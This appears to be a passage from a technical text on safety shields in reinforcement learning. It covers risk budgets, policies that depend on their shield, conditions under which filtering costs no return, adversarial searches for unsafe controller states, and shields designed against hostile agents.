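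The guarantee can be proved by working backwards. If the probability of a violation from each next state is at most that state's budget, the weighted sum is at most b, and so is the probability of a violation from the current state. The robust shield from June 2026 also keeps a budget, but it must cover the worst case in its set of transition probabilities.

A trained policy tends to use all the risk the shield allows, because staying below the limit brings no extra reward. Designers who set a limit of 5% should therefore expect a violation rate close to 5%, or about 50 violations in 1,000 runs. If the model understates the risk of the policy's favoured action, and the true risk is 2% per use, using it five times brings the total risk to 9.6%.

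The budget also makes the shield's decisions depend on the past. The shield may allow an action and later block the same action in the same place. An agent that can't observe its remaining budget can't learn why, and may waste it early on small gains.

### When the shield comes off

A policy can learn to depend on its shield. In the braking example, the simplest policy that reaches the boundary is one that never brakes. It always stops before the obstacle when the shield is on, but hits it at 20 m/s when the shield is off.

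Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a two-player version of the game Snake. Their shield calculates the risk of each turn during the game. The agent could win by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake, which is dangerous because the snakes have to come close to each other. Some shields also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked action. The table shows the number of wins in 1,000 games after training.

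| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a 1% limit and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% limit and penalties | 741 | 925 |

All three policies trained with a shield specialised in cutting off the opponent and neglected the apples. This tactic works well when the shield prevents crashes. With the 1% shield on, the agents never lost through a collision, only when the other snake finished its apples first. Without the shield, the same tactic made them collide more often than the unshielded agent.

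Without penalties, the agent has no reason to avoid crashes because it never experiences one. More surprisingly, adding penalties didn't close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent was penalized for moves that might cause a crash several steps later, and that it learned less from these penalties than it would have from crashing. In a version of the game that didn't reward cutting off the opponent, penalties from the strict shield reduced collisions considerably, but the agent that had trained without a shield was still safer on its own.

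Hamilton and colleagues found that agents only sometimes become dependent on a shield, and that this varied with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. In a two-dimensional docking task, agents trained under one type of shield docked in 92% of runs with it and 34% without it. When agents were penalised for the shield's interventions, the gap was smaller, with 73% docking with the shield and 46% without it. In the three-dimensional version, penalised agents docked about equally often with or without the shield (89% and 92%). Most of the pendulum agents didn't need the shield either. The clear exception was a group trained with one of the two learning algorithms on the shield's corrected actions instead of their own proposals. Without the shield, their runs ended after 65 of 200 steps on average, because the pendulum had tipped too far.

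Agents can depend on a shield even when they succeed almost as often without it. In the docking runs with 242 interventions, the agents succeeded in 85% of runs with the shield and 83% without it, but without it they broke the speed limit in 155 of 230 steps.

The size of the penalty also matters. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtracted α × ‖u_proposed − u_applied‖² from the reward at each step, so larger corrections reduced the reward more. They then scored how well the simulated drone followed its path, with a maximum of 250 points.

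| Penalty weight α | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the best return under the filter (α = 1) was almost useless without it. A penalty ten times larger removed the difference and lowered the return by less than 2%, which seems worthwhile for a drone whose filter might fail in flight. But returns varied much more from run to run without the filter, and every policy violated the constraints once the filter was off, including those with the highest penalties.

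These results matter even to designers who plan to keep the shield on. The F-16 system described in the first section stays inactive when a supporting subsystem fails. If the pilot were a policy trained under that system, the failure would leave the aircraft with a controller that may be worse than one trained without a shield. Designers should test the policy without the shield and count violations as well as successes.

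### When a shield costs nothing

So far, training under a shield looks like a mixed blessing. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, make the strongest case for it. They prove that a perfect filter does not lower the return that training can eventually reach. "Perfect" has two parts here:

1. Whatever the policy proposes, the action the filter executes keeps the system in the largest possible safe set.
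2. The filter never changes an action that is already safe. (Control engineers call this "least restrictive".)

The main idea of the proof is to treat the filter as part of the environment. Every policy is then safe when it acts through the filter, so none can achieve a higher return than the best safe policy. That policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so its return is the same with or without the filter. The best return under the filter therefore equals the best safe return. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary environments will also find it in the filtered one, provided the dynamics and rewards don't change over time.

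The theorem also requires every training run to start in the safe set and the same filter to stay on afterwards, so it doesn't contradict the Snake results. With the shield on, each of the four Snake policies won between 906 and 925 games, and the differences appeared only when the researchers removed it.

The consequences of an imperfect shield depend on how it fails. A shield that blocks some safe actions may reduce return, but the system stays safe. The safety guarantee is lost when the shield lets some unsafe actions through. The convergence result still applies, so training moves toward the best policy in the filtered environment. If the error allows a shortcut whose extra reward exceeds the penalty for a crash, that policy takes the shortcut despite the risk of crashing.

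Oh and colleagues could not build a perfect filter for their experiments because the exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six dimensions, and their simulated car had more than 40 observations. They trained neural networks to approximate it instead. One filter relied on a learned estimate of whether an action was safe. It let some violations through during training, though fewer than occurred with two standard methods that had no filter. A second filter simulated the car taking the proposed action and then following a learned fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the car ended up in a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

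The second filter had no violations in either task, and the policies trained under it earned at least as much return as the unfiltered ones. It may not be least restrictive, because it blocks actions from which a better fallback could have recovered. These errors reduce return rather than safety, which makes it the better design for a policy that will find every gap in a filter. It needs an accurate simulation of the car, which is easy to provide when the car is itself simulated.

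### Unsafe states close to the normal path

A small error can also push the system out of the safe set when its policy operates at the boundary. At 20 m/s, the example vehicle can be a metre further forward than expected and still stop if it is 45 metres from the obstacle, but at 25 metres the same error takes it out of the safe set. The state is then unrecoverable, because no controller can prevent a violation, even though none has occurred yet.

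*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, from 2020, reports a search for states near a controller's normal path from which the controller later breaks a safety rule. It covers 20 trained controllers for simulated walking robots, vehicles and aircraft. For an F-16 controller, random sampling near the path found such states in 0.01% of attempts, while a directed search found them in 2.60%. Random testing alone would therefore greatly understate the risk from an opponent who can choose the state.

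The researchers used the results to train a defence. A detector learned to distinguish states that led to violations from those that didn't. An auxiliary policy learned to return the system to states the detector classified as safe, and the shield switched to this policy whenever the detector flagged a state. Neither the detector nor the policy needs a model of the dynamics or access to the original controller's internals.

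The researchers first tested the shield on unsafe states found for the original controller, and it prevented between 82.6% and 100% of the violations. They then searched again, this time against the shielded controller. They found no unsafe states in three of the simpler tasks, but for a humanoid robot the number fell by only 22.93%, the smallest reduction. The search still succeeded in about 1.5% of attempts on the humanoid, compared with 2.0% before, although the shield had prevented 91.9% of its violations in the first test. A shield can therefore prevent nearly all the failures its designers know about and still leave most of those that a new search would find.

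The shield changed the average return by only 5.78%, but it offers no guarantee. The detector was trained only on the states that earlier searches found, and the auxiliary policy may work well after one training run and badly after the next. Some of the remaining states may also be unrecoverable, as when a robot's momentum will make it fall whatever its motors do, and the only remedy is to intervene earlier. The backward calculation described in the first section finds all such states when the model is right, but the learned detector can only approximate that calculation.

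### Playing against a hostile agent

Many of the risks in this section come from other agents, such as Pac-Man's ghosts or the opposing snake. Jansen and colleagues and Könighofer and colleagues both model these agents with fixed probabilities, which may come from observation. Suppose 99 out of 100 drivers gave way to the example vehicle at a junction. In a shield built on this figure, the risk of driving out is 1%. But the drivers may have given way to a vehicle that hesitated. If training produces a policy that always drives out, other drivers may respond differently, which would make the 1% estimate wrong.

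A shield computed as a game, like the one for the two drones in the first section, ignores probabilities and assumes a hostile driver who never gives way. If the vehicle needs three seconds to cross and other cars drive at up to 15 m/s, the shield lets it pull out only when the nearest car is more than 45 metres away. A policy that fully exploits this limit will pull out with the nearest car 46 metres away every time. This is safe as long as no car drives faster than 15 m/s, because the limit already assumes a car that approaches at that speed and doesn't slow down.

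Designers can also treat the agent under the shield as hostile. Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter rule that judges each action by what would happen if the agent made the worst choices from then on. This shield doesn't rely on the policy behaving well, but it can easily block everything, since almost any state is dangerous if the agent is trying to crash. The robust shield from June 2026 gives a similar assurance while blocking less. Its proof covers every policy that obeys the shield, including one that always takes the riskiest allowed action, because even a hostile policy can use up the budget only once.

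Against several hostile opponents, however, the game may have no safe starting position. Pac-Man never beat four ghosts that followed their usual habits, and ghosts that cooperated to trap him would be harder to beat. If even the safest strategy exceeds the permitted risk, no shield can meet the limit. The designers must then accept a higher limit or justify assuming that some of the ghosts are not hostile.
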